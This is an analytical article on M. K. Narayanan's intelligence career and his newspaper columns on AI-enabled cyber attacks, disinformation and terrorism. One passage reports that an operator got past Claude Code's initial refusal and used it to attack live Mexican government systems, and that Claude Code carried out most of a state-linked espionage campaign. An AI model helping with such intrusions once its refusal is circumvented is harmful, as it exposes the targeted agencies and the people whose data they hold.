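# M. K. Narayanan on AI-enabled cyber threats, intelligence and internal security

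## Narayanan's career, India's early cyber policy and the columns

M. K. Narayanan (born 1934) is a retired Indian intelligence officer. He twice headed the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, and from January 2005 to January 2010 he was National Security Adviser, the prime minister's chief adviser on national security. In retirement he has written opinion columns for The Hindu, a national English-language newspaper, on foreign policy and occasionally on digital threats. In those on digital threats, he argues that artificial intelligence (AI) makes cyber attacks, disinformation and terrorism more dangerous, and that states are badly prepared.

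Narayanan is not an engineer, and his short columns tend to list incidents and draw a warning from them without explaining how the attacks worked. Readers therefore rely to a fair extent on his experience, so it helps to know what that experience was and what its limits are.

### From the police to the prime minister's office

Narayanan joined the Indian Police Service in 1955 and, after a short posting in what was then Madras State, moved to the Intelligence Bureau in February 1959. He spent most of the next three decades there. He directed the Bureau from April 1987 to December 1989, then headed the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed the different agencies' reporting for the government, for about a year. He returned as the Bureau's director in January 1991 and retired in February 1992. domain-b's *M K Narayanan to handle NSA duties* (2005) instead dates his first term as director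 to 1989–90. India had no public internet access until 1995, so his career in the Bureau predates the threats he now writes about.

Manmohan Singh, who became prime minister in May 2004, brought Narayanan back as special adviser on internal security. When the National Security Adviser, J. N. Dixit, died in January 2005, Singh gave Narayanan his duties "till further orders", as domain-b reported. Narayanan held them for five years. Besides handling internal security, he played a significant part in negotiating India's civil nuclear agreement with the United States.

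The post of National Security Adviser links intelligence and policy. Hormis Tharakan, a former head of India's external intelligence agency, the Research and Analysis Wing, described the structure at a 2019 panel that Narayanan moderated. The Synergia Foundation's *Reimagining Intelligence* reports the discussion. The National Security Council, made up of the prime minister and five senior ministers, is at the top. A Strategic Policy Group under the Cabinet Secretary, India's top civil servant, works out options for the Council. The Adviser is the Council's member secretary and coordinates the work. Narayanan, who had held the post himself, was critical of the arrangement. He thought it reduced the direct contact that agency heads once had with political leaders, and that an Adviser who briefs the prime minister will sometimes override the intelligence chiefs with his own opinions. He thought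 that separating intelligence from policy might give better results.

The worst event of his term came in November 2008, when gunmen from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre in Mumbai, killing more than 160 people. Narayanan offered to resign over the failures that allowed the attack, but Singh asked him to stay. In 2014 he said publicly that the government had held intelligence about the attacks. When he passed on the view, in an October 2023 column, that Israel had trusted AI too much before the Hamas attack, he was writing about the kind of failure over which he had offered to resign.

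He left the post in January 2010 to become Governor of West Bengal, a largely ceremonial office that he held until June 2014.

He later became executive chairman of CyQureX, a cyber-security company. According to a promotional profile in the trade magazine CIOTechOutlook in 2019, CyQureX was a joint venture between the Hinduja Group, an Indian-founded conglomerate, and NJK Holding, an American investment company. It was based in Britain, had a development centre in Bangalore, and sold data protection and secure network access to companies and governments. Narayanan was chairman by the time of that profile, though it is unclear when he took the post. He has since left it. The Dukakis Institute's *The Explosion of Digital Uncertainty*, a republished version of his October 2023 column, lists him as a former chairman in its author's note. He therefore made some of his public warnings about cyber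 attacks while he chaired a company that sold protection against them.

### Cyber policy between 2005 and 2010

India had the beginnings of a cyber-security apparatus when Narayanan took office, and little more when he left. Devanny and Laudrain trace its growth in *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft* (2025). In 2004 the government created the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for responding to cyber incidents, and the National Technical Research Organisation, a technical intelligence agency within the Prime Minister's Office. Legal reform followed in 2008, but India's first National Cyber Security Policy came only in 2013.

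The 2008 reform amended the Information Technology Act of 2000. Devanny and Laudrain say it was meant to give cyber operations a better legal basis and to protect critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would harm a whole country, such as power grids, banks and telecoms. A new section, 70B, turned CERT-In from an existing team into a statutory agency responsible for collecting and analysing incident reports, issuing alerts and coordinating the response. CERT-In can also demand information from service providers, data centres and companies, and refusal can bring up to a year in prison. Another new section, 66F, created an offence of cyber terrorism with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

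These powers came into force in October 2009, about three months before Narayanan's five years ended. Section 70A provided for a separate agency to protect critical information infrastructure, but the government did not set it up until 2014.

It is unclear how much of this was Narayanan's doing. The two agencies of 2004 predated his term, and the 2013 policy, which promised better protection of critical systems, partnerships with the private sector and wider public awareness, came three years after he left office. The amendment came during his term, but a different ministry was responsible for legislation on information technology, and Devanny and Laudrain do not connect him with it.

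He could have influenced cyber policy through the National Security Council and its Secretariat, the permanent staff that serves it, but the timing again suggests he deserves little credit. The National Cyber Security Coordinator's office, which is now part of the Secretariat and has the main coordinating role in domestic cyber security, grew out of the 2013 reform. In 2008 an Adviser had authority over the subject but no dedicated official to run it. Little about Indian security policy in those years is public, so he may well have pushed for more in private. Still, the available record does not support calling him an architect of India's cyber defences.

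### The intrusions of 2009 and 2010

In his last weeks as Adviser, the problem reached his own office. On 15 January 2010 the Indo-Asian News Service (2010) carried the government's first official response to a television report that hackers from China had targeted computers in the Prime Minister's Office a month earlier. The prime minister's media adviser, Harish Khare, said there had been "no breach".

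Narayanan then gave The Times of London a fuller account, which Rediff's *Chinese tried to hack our computers* relayed to Indian readers. He said that his office and other departments had received an e-mail with a PDF attachment on 15 December 2009. The PDF contained a Trojan, a program that looks harmless but, once opened, lets an outsider control the computer and copy or delete its files. The government detected it and ordered officials not to log on until it was gone. That order seems at odds with Khare's version, because it implies that the malware had presumably reached some officials' computers, though it doesn't show that anyone took anything.

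Narayanan was more careful than the headlines about who was responsible. "People seem to be fairly sure it was the Chinese," he told The Times, adding that the exact source was difficult to find. Part of the case against China was that American companies had reported attacks from there on the same day. Google was among the targets of that wave and was threatening to leave the Chinese market over it. Beijing rejected his claim as baseless, as DW's *India, China in Cyber Hacking Row* (2010) reported on 19 January. Narayanan considered his suspicion well founded but offered no technical evidence for it in public. He expected China to take up more of India's attention, but he still ranked militants based in Pakistan as the main threat.

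Firmer evidence that Indian secrets were leaking came from outside the government in April, when the Information Warfare Monitor and the Shadowserver Foundation published *Shadows in the Cloud* (2010). The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had worked with partners for eight months to trace a spying operation whose first signs appeared in the offices of Tibetan exiles in India. One of their methods was to register internet addresses that the attackers had used and abandoned. Infected computers kept trying to contact those addresses, which allowed the researchers to detect them.

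The attackers had built their network in layers. An infected computer first checked for instructions on ordinary services such as Twitter, Google Groups, Blogspot or Yahoo Mail, where its traffic would not stand out. From there it connected to accounts on free web hosts. When the hosts shut those accounts down, it switched to a stable core of servers in China.

The researchers recovered some of what the attackers had stolen, including 1,500 letters sent from the Dalai Lama's office between January and November 2009 and visa applications from people of 13 nationalities to Indian missions in Afghanistan. They also recovered Indian government documents: two marked "secret", six "restricted" and five "confidential", plus what appeared to be a piece of encrypted diplomatic correspondence. According to International Business Times' *China-based cyber-spies targeted India*, some of the material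 came from the National Security Council Secretariat and included secret assessments of security in India's north-eastern states and of the Maoist insurgency. Narayanan had been the Council's member secretary until that January, and the timing of the investigation suggests that at least part of the operation ran while he was in office.

The Information Warfare Monitor and Shadowserver Foundation had no direct evidence that the documents came off government computers. Officials may have copied them onto personal machines, in which case their habits were as much to blame as weak defences. The researchers also found no evidence that the Chinese state was behind the operation. They traced the attackers to the city of Chengdu and found links to two people in the hacking community there, but could not establish who had run the operation or why. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Shadow Network*,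 an entry in a database of cyber operations, goes further and names China as the suspected sponsor.

The Shadow network and the e-mail of 15 December are separate cases, so the Toronto findings do not confirm what Narayanan told The Times. They do make it more believable that somebody was trying hard to read his office's files. The two cases, both carried out by people using ordinary malware, are probably the closest thing to first-hand experience behind his later writing on cyber espionage.

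### The columns and talks

The texts that Narayanan wrote himself are the best guide to his views. The main ones on digital threats all appeared in The Hindu:

- 14 June 2021, "The world is hardly wired for cyber resilience". Resilience is the ability of a system to keep working, or recover quickly, when part of it fails or comes under attack. The IAS Hub's *The world is hardly wired for cyber* (2021) lists his examples, all of them attacks on American targets. They include Hafnium, a Chinese group that exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed) in Microsoft software, and the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier, with ransomware, which locks or steals data until the victim pays.
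- By 12 February 2022, "Taking a byte out of cyber threats". He urges states to prepare for a rash of smaller strikes instead of waiting for one "Big Bang" attack. The history he gives, in the summary by IAS Parliament's *Taking a Byte out of Cyber Threats* (2022), starts with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet is the standard example of an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.
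- 19 October 2023, on the "explosion of digital uncertainty", a date that comes from the blog post *Exponential Explosion of Digital Uncertainty* (2023). This is his broadest statement on AI.
- 13 August 2024, "Disinformation, AI and 'cyber chakravyuh'". The last word is the name of a spiral battle formation in the Mahabharata, easier to enter than to leave. The subject, as Drishti IAS's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* outlines it, is AI-enabled disinformation, cyber attacks and everyday online fraud.

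Several of these summaries come from firms that coach candidates for India's civil service examination, for whom his columns are standard reading. The summaries are paraphrases, so a striking phrase in one may not be his.

His talks survive only in other people's reports, so they are weaker evidence of what he thinks:

- 16 January 2019, a seminar in Kolkata on cyber terrorism and the economy. The date is in the Bengal Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Cyber Terrorism and the Economy*, the organiser's own record.
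- 2019, the Synergia Conclave, where he moderated the panel of former intelligence chiefs and spoke about how digital technology has changed their trade.

The journalist Krishna Mali's report of the Kolkata talk, *M.K. Narayanan*, does not mention AI. Narayanan placed India among the five countries that suffer most from complex cyber attacks. He said that once malicious code reaches the open market, hackers anywhere can buy it and put it to new uses, and that the spread of connected devices would multiply the problem. He called quantum computing a "demonic" threat and wanted government and industry to replace old encryption before it arrived. He was therefore already alarmed about digital security before AI became central to the debate, and some of what he now says about AI repeats older worries that he now attributes to AI.

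By the October 2023 column, AI had become his main subject. In about a thousand words, he discusses in turn the fragility of layered software, cognitive warfare, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the war between Israel and Hamas. He defines cognitive warfare as the use of technology to change what a population believes and how it behaves, often without its knowledge, and AGI as AI that is equal or superior to human intelligence. Each topic gets a few paragraphs at most, and he seldom names a source for a claim. He expects AGI "sooner rather than later" but gives no date.

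The 2024 column followed the Paris Olympics, where experts had expected new kinds of digital attacks, but the Games passed without a significant incident. In Vajiram IAS's summary, that outcome does little to reduce the alarm, which raises the question of what evidence would reduce it. The column is the most recent of the pieces listed here, so none of them covers what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026.

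## AI in cyber attacks and espionage

Narayanan makes his case about cyber attacks in pieces, across the two talks of 2019 and the columns of 2022 and 2024. He argues that connected devices and cloud storage give attackers more ways in, that malicious code passes from one attacker to another, and that attackers are moving from stealing information to damaging machinery. He adds that AI makes all of this faster, larger in scale and harder to see through. He explains the earlier steps better than AI's role, even though AI alarms him most in the later columns.

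### More ways in, and code that others can reuse

Organisations used to protect a network much as they protected a building, with trusted machines inside a guarded boundary. At the Kolkata seminar in January 2019, according to Mali, Narayanan said that growing interconnectivity had "effectively demolished traditional security perimeters". Every camera, meter or phone that joins a network is another computer that somebody has to keep up to date, and a neglected one can give an intruder a route to the rest. Cloud storage also weakens the perimeter, because a company's data sits on a provider's machines and staff reach it from anywhere. Synergia Foundation's *Future of Security* (2019), a report of his talk that November, adds that cloud systems differ so much from older ones that familiar defences stop working, though this may be the foundation's conclusion rather than Narayanan's.

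Narayanan said that Aadhaar, the biometric identity number that India issues to its residents, was becoming increasingly common. He then said that people could mask their identities online more easily, but did not explain how the two were connected. He also predicted that cyber espionage would grow exponentially, without supporting the claim.

His claim that hackers buy and repurpose malicious code has much better support. In April 2017, Business Standard recounted, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released programs stolen from America's National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect some 200,000 systems in 150 countries. The security company Quick Heal detected more than 48,000 instances in India, according to Drishti IAS. Criminals had repurposed a tool the NSA built for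 its own use, largely as Narayanan describes, although the Shadow Brokers had given it away rather than sold it.

Microsoft had issued a fix for the weakness in March, but WannaCry still spread because many organisations had not installed it or were running versions of Windows too old to get it. Reused code is dangerous largely because people are slow to repair flaws they already know about, a point that Mali's account of the talk omits.

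### From information systems to machinery

By November 2019 Narayanan was saying that attackers were rapidly shifting from information technology to operational technology. Intruders in information systems can read, steal or lock files, while those in operational technology can cause physical effects by making a pump, turbine or power line malfunction. Stuxnet, the first case in his 2022 column, did this to Iran's uranium centrifuges.

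The examples in the August 2024 column are weaker evidence of this shift than he seems to think. Dhyeya IAS's *Disinformation, AI, and the ‘Cyber Chakravyuh’* (2024) lists four: Stuxnet, WannaCry, the Petya malware of 2017 and Shamoon, a virus that struck the oil company Saudi Aramco. Only Stuxnet was built to damage industrial equipment. The other three mainly disabled ordinary computers, although some of their victims ran hospitals, ports and power companies.

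Some of the details are also wrong. Dhyeya IAS and Next IAS both say that Stuxnet physically degraded over 200,000 computers. Stuxnet infected roughly that many but left most of them unharmed. It physically damaged nearly 1,000 centrifuges, the figure given in Gokulam Seek IAS's *Disinformation, AI and ‘cyber chakravyuh’*. Both summaries also date the Aramco attack to 2017, but it happened in 2012. Since the two coaching firms make the same mistakes in nearly the same words, the errors probably come from the column.

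Attacks on office computers can stop physical operations. Colonial Pipeline, one of Narayanan's examples from 2021, shut down its fuel line after ransomware hit its business systems. The 2019 breach at India's Kudankulam nuclear plant, included in Dhyeya IAS's summary, had milder consequences. The operator said the malware had reached an administrative computer on a network separate from the plant's controls. Infrastructure is therefore at risk more often because a company cannot run its equipment safely without its ordinary computers than because someone has seized the equipment.

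Narayanan's figure for the total damage is also uncertain. In the 2022 column he put the cost of cyber attacks in 2021 at $3–4 trillion. The security company McAfee had estimated the global cost of cybercrime at a little over $1 trillion in 2020, while the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures had forecast $6 trillion for 2021. The estimates differ so much partly because they count different things, such as lost productivity and damage to reputation. His figure lies between them and is best read as a rough indication that the losses were very large.

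### The CrowdStrike outage and the "cyber chakravyuh"

The title of the 2024 column refers to the chakravyuh, a battle formation that served to confuse and disorient the enemy, as Jha explains in *How an AI-powered Chakravyuh can weave intelligent deception tactics*. The young warrior Abhimanyu broke into one, could not get out and died inside. Gokulam Seek IAS takes Narayanan's "cyber chakravyuh" to mean a digital trap with no escape. In Jha's article, defenders instead build the maze and attackers get lost in it.

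Narayanan's best illustration of the trap was an accident, the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American cyber-security company, sent its customers a routine update that contained faulty code, and more than eight million Windows computers failed. The Straits Times (2024) reported that airlines grounded flights and businesses came to a standstill from the United States to Asia. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that Sky News went off the air and American Social Security offices closed for a day. The fault was in CrowdStrike's product, which runs on Windows, though several summaries of the column blame a Windows update.

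Narayanan treated the outage as a preview of a massive cyber attack, and the comparison has a sound technical basis. Companies such as CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Apple have direct, trusted access to their customers' machines (Stanford CIS, 2024), and customers generally install what these companies send. One supplier's mistake can therefore reach millions of computers within hours, and so could malicious code if an attacker got inside the supplier first. Hackers had already done this at SolarWinds, an American software company, by secretly altering its updates. Jen Easterly, then head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, drew much the same lesson as Narayanan, that bad things will still happen, whether faulty code or Chinese hackers cause them.

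The outage shows how far damage can spread, but it gives little indication of how likely such an attack is. The SolarWinds hackers used their access to spy, and crashing their victims' computers would have given them away. An intelligence service that gets into a major supplier will often prefer to remain undetected, at least in peacetime.

The damage in India was also smaller than the column implies. The summaries list stock exchanges among the services disrupted, and Next IAS notes that CERT-In classed the incident as "critical". But Takshashila Institution's *Looking beyond the infamous file 291* found that India had no major disruption outside sectors such as airlines, and that its banks and stock exchanges were hardly affected.

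AI had no part in any of this. Narayanan seems to have accepted this, since Vajiram IAS's *Disinformation, AI and Cyber Chakravyuh* (2024) reports that he compared the outage to an attack "AI-enabled or otherwise". The comparison also fits poorly with his 2022 advice not to wait for one "Big Bang" attack.

### What he says AI adds

Vajiram IAS's summary gives the clearest account of how AI would help an attacker. AI programs can search networks for weaknesses, launch attacks and adjust them as defenders respond, so an attack can spread widely before anyone contains it. The attacker can release convincing disinformation at the same time, leaving victims unsure what is happening.

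This mechanism is plausible, but it may not be Narayanan's. Dhyeya IAS and Next IAS, summarising the same column, connect AI mainly with deepfakes and false posts and have no comparable passage on hacking. Vajiram IAS gives no example of such an attack and may well have added the explanation for its students. If so, Narayanan himself asserted that AI would make cyber attacks worse but said little about how.

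In 2019, Narayanan told the Synergia audience that AI could not solve every cyber problem and that badly designed AI could cause many new ones. The CrowdStrike outage was roughly this kind of failure, because a product meant to protect computers disabled them, though the cause was an ordinary coding error.

### Faster and cheaper attacks in 2025 and 2026

Much better evidence has appeared since the column. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, collects much of it. CrowdStrike counted 89 per cent more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, most of them using familiar methods. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing e-mails written by AI as on traditional ones. Attackers now begin looking for vulnerable machines within minutes of a flaw's public announcement,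 often before security teams have finished reading about it. These figures support what Narayanan says about speed, scale and deception, though CrowdStrike and Microsoft both sell protection against such attacks.

CSIS is more specific than Narayanan about who gains. Elite state hackers already had most of these abilities. When the Russian group Fancy Bear built AI into a piece of malware called LAMEHUG, CrowdStrike saw no meaningful improvement in its effectiveness. Beginners can pay as little as $300 to rent a tool that writes malicious code, but the code often contains errors they can't recognise. The groups in between gain the most, such as the ransomware gang Akira and North Korea's hackers, who know enough to check what the AI produces and previously lacked the staff to work at scale. That qualifies Narayanan's picture of hackers anywhere in the world buying code and putting it to new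 uses, because they also need the skill to check it.

North Korea also provides the best support for his loosely argued point about masked identities. Its operatives apply for remote jobs at Western technology firms under false names. They use AI to create photographs for the invented applicants, disguise their faces in video interviews and then do the programming work, sometimes in three or four jobs at once. The jobs bring in money and put the operatives inside the companies.

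In November 2025 Anthropic, the American AI company, disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude Code, its programming agent, carried out most of the tasks, from studying the targets to extracting their data. A Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible. In a separate breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, one skilled operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers. Claude Code at first refused to help, but the operator got around its safeguards and was attacking live systems 40 minutes later. The AI tools let this operator do the work of a team, but they acted much less autonomously than Claude Code had in the espionage campaign, because the operator directed every stage.

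AI may also make spies harder to identify. Investigators look for habits in a hacker's code, quirks of language and regular working hours, and CSIS points out that AI can erase all three. Narayanan had already faced this problem in the 2009 e-mail attack on his office.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. In tests it developed working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, 72.4 per cent of the time. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release to the public and gave access to a limited group of companies and organisations.

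IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, a May 2026 brief from an Indian defence think tank, explains why the results caused such alarm. Mythos found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Human reviewers have limited time and tend to concentrate on newer code, whereas Mythos examined old code just as readily. It also found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser after a single initial instruction. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in a similar study with human guidance.

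The scan that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but that understates the cost of finding it, because nobody knew beforehand which scan would succeed. The full series of about 1,000 scans cost $20,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

Finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it used to be separate jobs, and the time between them gave defenders a chance to repair the software. Mythos did both in one go. IDSA concludes that it changed the pace of existing threats but did not create a new kind, since the flaws were already there. This seems right about the methods of attack, but it understates the effect of making unknown flaws easy to find. Zero-day vulnerabilities were valuable partly because they were scarce, and defences designed for an attacker with one or two of them may not cope with dozens.

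Restricting access to Mythos gained less time than it might have. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber abilities. Two independent laboratories, Vidoc and AISLE, also reproduced similar findings, though less accurately, with cheaper models that anyone could use.

After the Mythos announcement, CSIS still called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational", but that judgement soon became outdated. By October, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) were writing in *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* about AI malware, found in India and abroad, that spreads from machine to machine by itself.

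CSIS's broader point is better supported. Ransomware, social engineering and the theft of login details are old methods, and AI has mainly made them faster and cheaper. In 82 per cent of the intrusions detected in 2025, the attackers used no malware, and many attackers logged in with stolen or leaked passwords. This pattern is much closer to the many smaller attacks Narayanan predicted in 2022 than to the single catastrophe he thought the CrowdStrike outage foreshadowed.

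### Quantum computers and encryption

Narayanan also fears that quantum computers will break the encryption that protects critical systems. At the Synergia Conclave, he said they would unravel it "in a flash" and that no password or biometric would survive.

The main claim is correct. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret key. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time, such as finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a known number. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly, as mathematicians have known since 1994. An attacker with such a machine could read intercepted messages or forge the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine.

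The rest is exaggerated. A quantum computer would help an attacker much less in guessing a strong password, and it has no special ability to defeat fingerprint or face recognition. The foundation's report also says that quantum computers produce hyper-realistic fake images, but generative AI does this on ordinary chips. Either Narayanan or whoever wrote up his talk confused the two technologies.

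Still, his advice in Kolkata to replace old encryption before the threat arrives is sound. Even a prompt switch may come too late to protect some secrets, because a spy agency can store encrypted messages today and read them once it has a machine that can break the encryption.

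## Disinformation, terrorism and intelligence failure

In his October 2023 column, "The explosion of digital uncertainty", Narayanan worries more about attacks on people's beliefs than about attacks on computers. He ranks cognitive warfare alongside war at sea, in the air and in space. He writes that it mainly targets institutions, especially governments, and that those who wage it include powerful non-state actors who manipulate the news media.

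### How cognitive warfare works

Narayanan describes the following steps in the text that the Dukakis Institute republished, though he never sets them out in order. Somebody floods a country with false content that passes for truth and with imitations of familiar voices. People find they can't tell real from fake, so they stop trusting what they read and hear, including what is genuine. The government then struggles to govern because its citizens no longer believe it. For instance, an evacuation order does little good if many residents think it is a hoax.

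He calls the overall result "truth decay". Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, popularised the phrase in 2018 and blamed mostly older causes, such as political polarisation, social media and round-the-clock news. Narayanan blames AI much more than they did but offers no evidence for this.

Some experimental evidence suggests that fakes lead to distrust. In 2020 the political scientists Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions were more likely to leave viewers unsure than to fool them, and the unsure viewers trusted news on social media less. This is close to what Narayanan describes, though the researchers used only one video and measured attitudes straight afterwards.

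The inference from distrust to a government that can't govern is much weaker. Many democracies have had low trust in politicians and the press for decades, and they still collect taxes and hold elections. Narayanan gives no example of a state that lost control because its people could no longer tell what was true.

Narayanan also argues that AI puts companies' intangible assets directly at risk. He writes that almost a third of companies in advanced countries invest more in intangibles than in physical assets, and that intangibles make up over half the market value of the top 500 companies. These figures show what companies own, but they are very little evidence of what AI might do to it. A convincing fake can hurt a brand, and a thief can copy a design without entering a building, but he mentions neither.

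### Forecasts about AGI

Narayanan expects AGI to be as radical a change as the Industrial Revolution and more dangerous than anything people have faced so far. He says machines now produce many of the advances in AI. That claim was an exaggeration in 2023 and is much less of one now.

Narayanan predicts that AGI systems will make decisions that nobody can foresee or control. He doesn't say why, but a standard argument is that engineers train these systems on examples instead of writing rules for every case. A system may therefore behave as intended in training but differently in a situation the training did not cover.

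His forecast of social disorder is weaker. He predicts that jobs will be lost, then inequality will rise, and finally "social anarchy will rule the streets". His only evidence is his claim that this is already happening in some of the cities closest to technological innovation. He presumably means San Francisco, but AGI has caused none of the visible misery there, much of which is due to expensive housing and fentanyl.

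Yannick Veilleux-Lepage has since made a better case for a similar claim. *From the Editors* summarises his argument in introducing an issue of the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy. AI is changing labour markets, the authority of institutions and people's relationships, and he thinks the resulting grievances could lead to political violence even if the people who commit it never use AI. They may also pick targets that counter-terrorism agencies don't watch now. His argument supplies the link that Narayanan left out, between losing a job or a place in society and taking to the streets. But it is a framework for thinking about future violence, and it doesn't show that AI will cause anarchy.

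Narayanan's best-argued forecast is "digital colonialism", in which a few places will control AGI and everyone else will send them raw data and buy back the products made from it. He compares this to the East India Company, under whose rule India came to export raw cotton and import British cloth. The analogy explains who profits better than it explains what is scarce, because a country can export data and still keep it, which it can't do with cotton. Most countries lack the computing power and expertise to use their data, and keeping it at home would not by itself supply either.

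Narayanan lists fake content and cloned voices among the effects of AGI, but generative AI could already produce both when he was writing. His warning about disinformation therefore doesn't depend on whether he is right about AGI.

### Taiwan's election

The August 2024 column gives actual cases, which the 2023 column lacked. The first is Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024, before which fake posts and videos spread widely. According to the Vajiram IAS summary, many people blamed China, but the deeper problem was that AI had made it easy to pass off disinformation as truth. Next IAS instead describes the reality behind the accusation as "murkier", which makes Narayanan sound doubtful about China's role.

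The Strategist's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*, an Australian analysis, identified two China-based operations. One was probably Spamouflage, the Chinese Communist Party's largest network of fake social media accounts, which used AI-generated presenters to promote a document called "The Secret History" of Taiwan's outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. The other circulated supposedly leaked government papers and a fake paternity test. In *Artificial Intelligence and Information Warfare*, an Indian military think-tank article, Soni and Swarnakar (2025) treat the Spamouflage campaign as a model of how AI can make such operations faster and more accurate.

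Gateway House, an Indian foreign-policy institute, found that the material framed the vote as a choice between peace through unification with China and war through the policies of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party. It was also meant to make voters doubt that the United States would support them. AI-made content, including manipulated voices and fake news anchors, had been circulating since August 2023.

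But the campaign's target, Lai Ching-te's party, won the presidency. Lai took about 40 per cent of the vote and his opponents conceded the same evening, which hardly fits the "widespread confusion and chaos" in Vajiram IAS's summary. The fakes may still have had some effect, as his party had won 57 per cent in 2020, but an obvious alternative explanation for the drop is that a third candidate drew over a quarter of the vote. The Strategist's analysts worried more about other countries, where voters might be more divided and less used to Chinese propaganda.

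China has continued its disinformation campaigns against Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in January that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had detected more than 1.5 million controversial posts from over 10,800 suspicious accounts, with most of the activity linked to China. The newspaper also cited a Pentagon report that China had timed such campaigns to coincide with its military exercises around the island in May and October 2024, using accounts that impersonated Taiwanese citizens. These figures indicate how much effort China is making, but they don't measure how many people changed their minds.

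### Evidence from voters, and from India and Ukraine

Experiments measure persuasion better. Hause Lin and colleagues, writing in Nature in December 2025, had voters chat with an AI model that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition voters shifted by around ten points. The models persuaded voters mainly by offering facts and evidence, some of it wrong.

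Those are large effects by the standards of political advertising. However, the participants had agreed to have the conversation, unlike most people who scroll past a political post. The experiment also involved no fake videos or cloned voices. If AI starts to swing elections, it may do so more through argument than through the forgeries that Narayanan worries about. In that case, teaching people to spot deepfakes would not help much.

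There were many forgeries in India's 2024 election. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, describes misleading videos of Bollywood stars. It also describes 14 AI-generated adverts with Hindu supremacist content, which Meta approved. Campaigners had submitted the adverts to test Meta's checks and withdrew them before anyone saw them, so Meta's approval showed a weakness in its moderation, but the adverts had no effect on voters.

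Fakes about the armed forces are probably the more serious problem for Indian security. Open's *Operation Fake News* reports a flood of them, including a video in which the new Army chief appears to accuse the government of hiding deaths during Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. Officials suspected the video at once because the claim was so improbable, but the quality of the audio and the morphing worried them. The heads of the government's media departments now meet regularly to share information. In a real crisis, a fake like this could do harm even if it were debunked within a few hours.

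Narayanan's other case is Ukraine, where, according to Dhyeya IAS, he held that both sides had combined disinformation with cyber attacks and badly disrupted telecoms and power. AI played little part in this disruption. In December 2023 Russian hackers used a conventional break-in to cut off some 24 million customers of Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and missiles and drones have done most of the damage to the power grid. The best-known deepfake of the war, a March 2022 video of President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender, was crude. Zelensky denied it within hours, and his soldiers kept fighting.

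### Terrorism and the hidden web

Narayanan's views on terrorism are older than his interest in AI. In *National Security*, a lecture to India's National Investigation Agency, Narayanan (2014) called terrorist groups "the foremost exploiters of digital networks". His main example was the Mumbai attack, which had led the government to set up the agency. The gunmen's handlers in Pakistan directed them by internet phone, hid behind an address in a third country and relied on satellite navigation.

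He went further in November 2019, when, according to the Synergia Foundation, he said that terrorists had become expert at exploiting the Dark Net, a part of the internet that requires special software and hides its users' identities. He said planners in a safe house abroad could choose a target, find people to attack it and select a weapon made from everyday items without crossing a border. He also said there were specific examples, but the foundation's report doesn't name any.

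Mumbai fits only partly. The handlers stayed abroad, but the gunmen came by sea, and David Headley, an American working for Lashkar-e-Taiba, had scouted the targets in person. A plot in Hyderabad is a closer match. Islamic State handlers in Syria needed only ordinary phone apps to coach a group of recruits through encrypted messages, including on where to collect their weapons. Police arrested the recruits in June 2016.

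Narayanan does not mention AI in the lecture or in this part of the talk. The closest he comes to linking AI with terrorism is in Dhyeya IAS's summary of his 2024 column, where a passage on AI-driven threats mentions possible digital attacks by known terror groups. So he has asserted that AI adds to the terrorist threat without really explaining how.

Others have since supplied the explanation. *Emerging technologies and non state actors* (2026), from UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute, reports that violent groups increasingly use AI to improve propaganda and speed up recruitment. The software that recommends products to shoppers needs little adaptation to produce extremist material. The July issue of RSIS's *Counter Terrorist Trends and Analyses* (2026), a Singaporean journal, carried articles on whether AI systems can radicalise their users and on AI agents as recruiters.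 A chatbot could in principle do the patient, personal work that used to limit how many people one recruiter could handle.

Indian officials share the general worry. Singh (2026) notes in *India's New PRAHAAR Doctrine and the Regional Terrorism Landscape* that terrorists' growing use of digital platforms is part of the background to India's first comprehensive counter-terrorism doctrine, released in February. In November, India warned the United Nations about terrorists' use of emerging technologies, according to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026).

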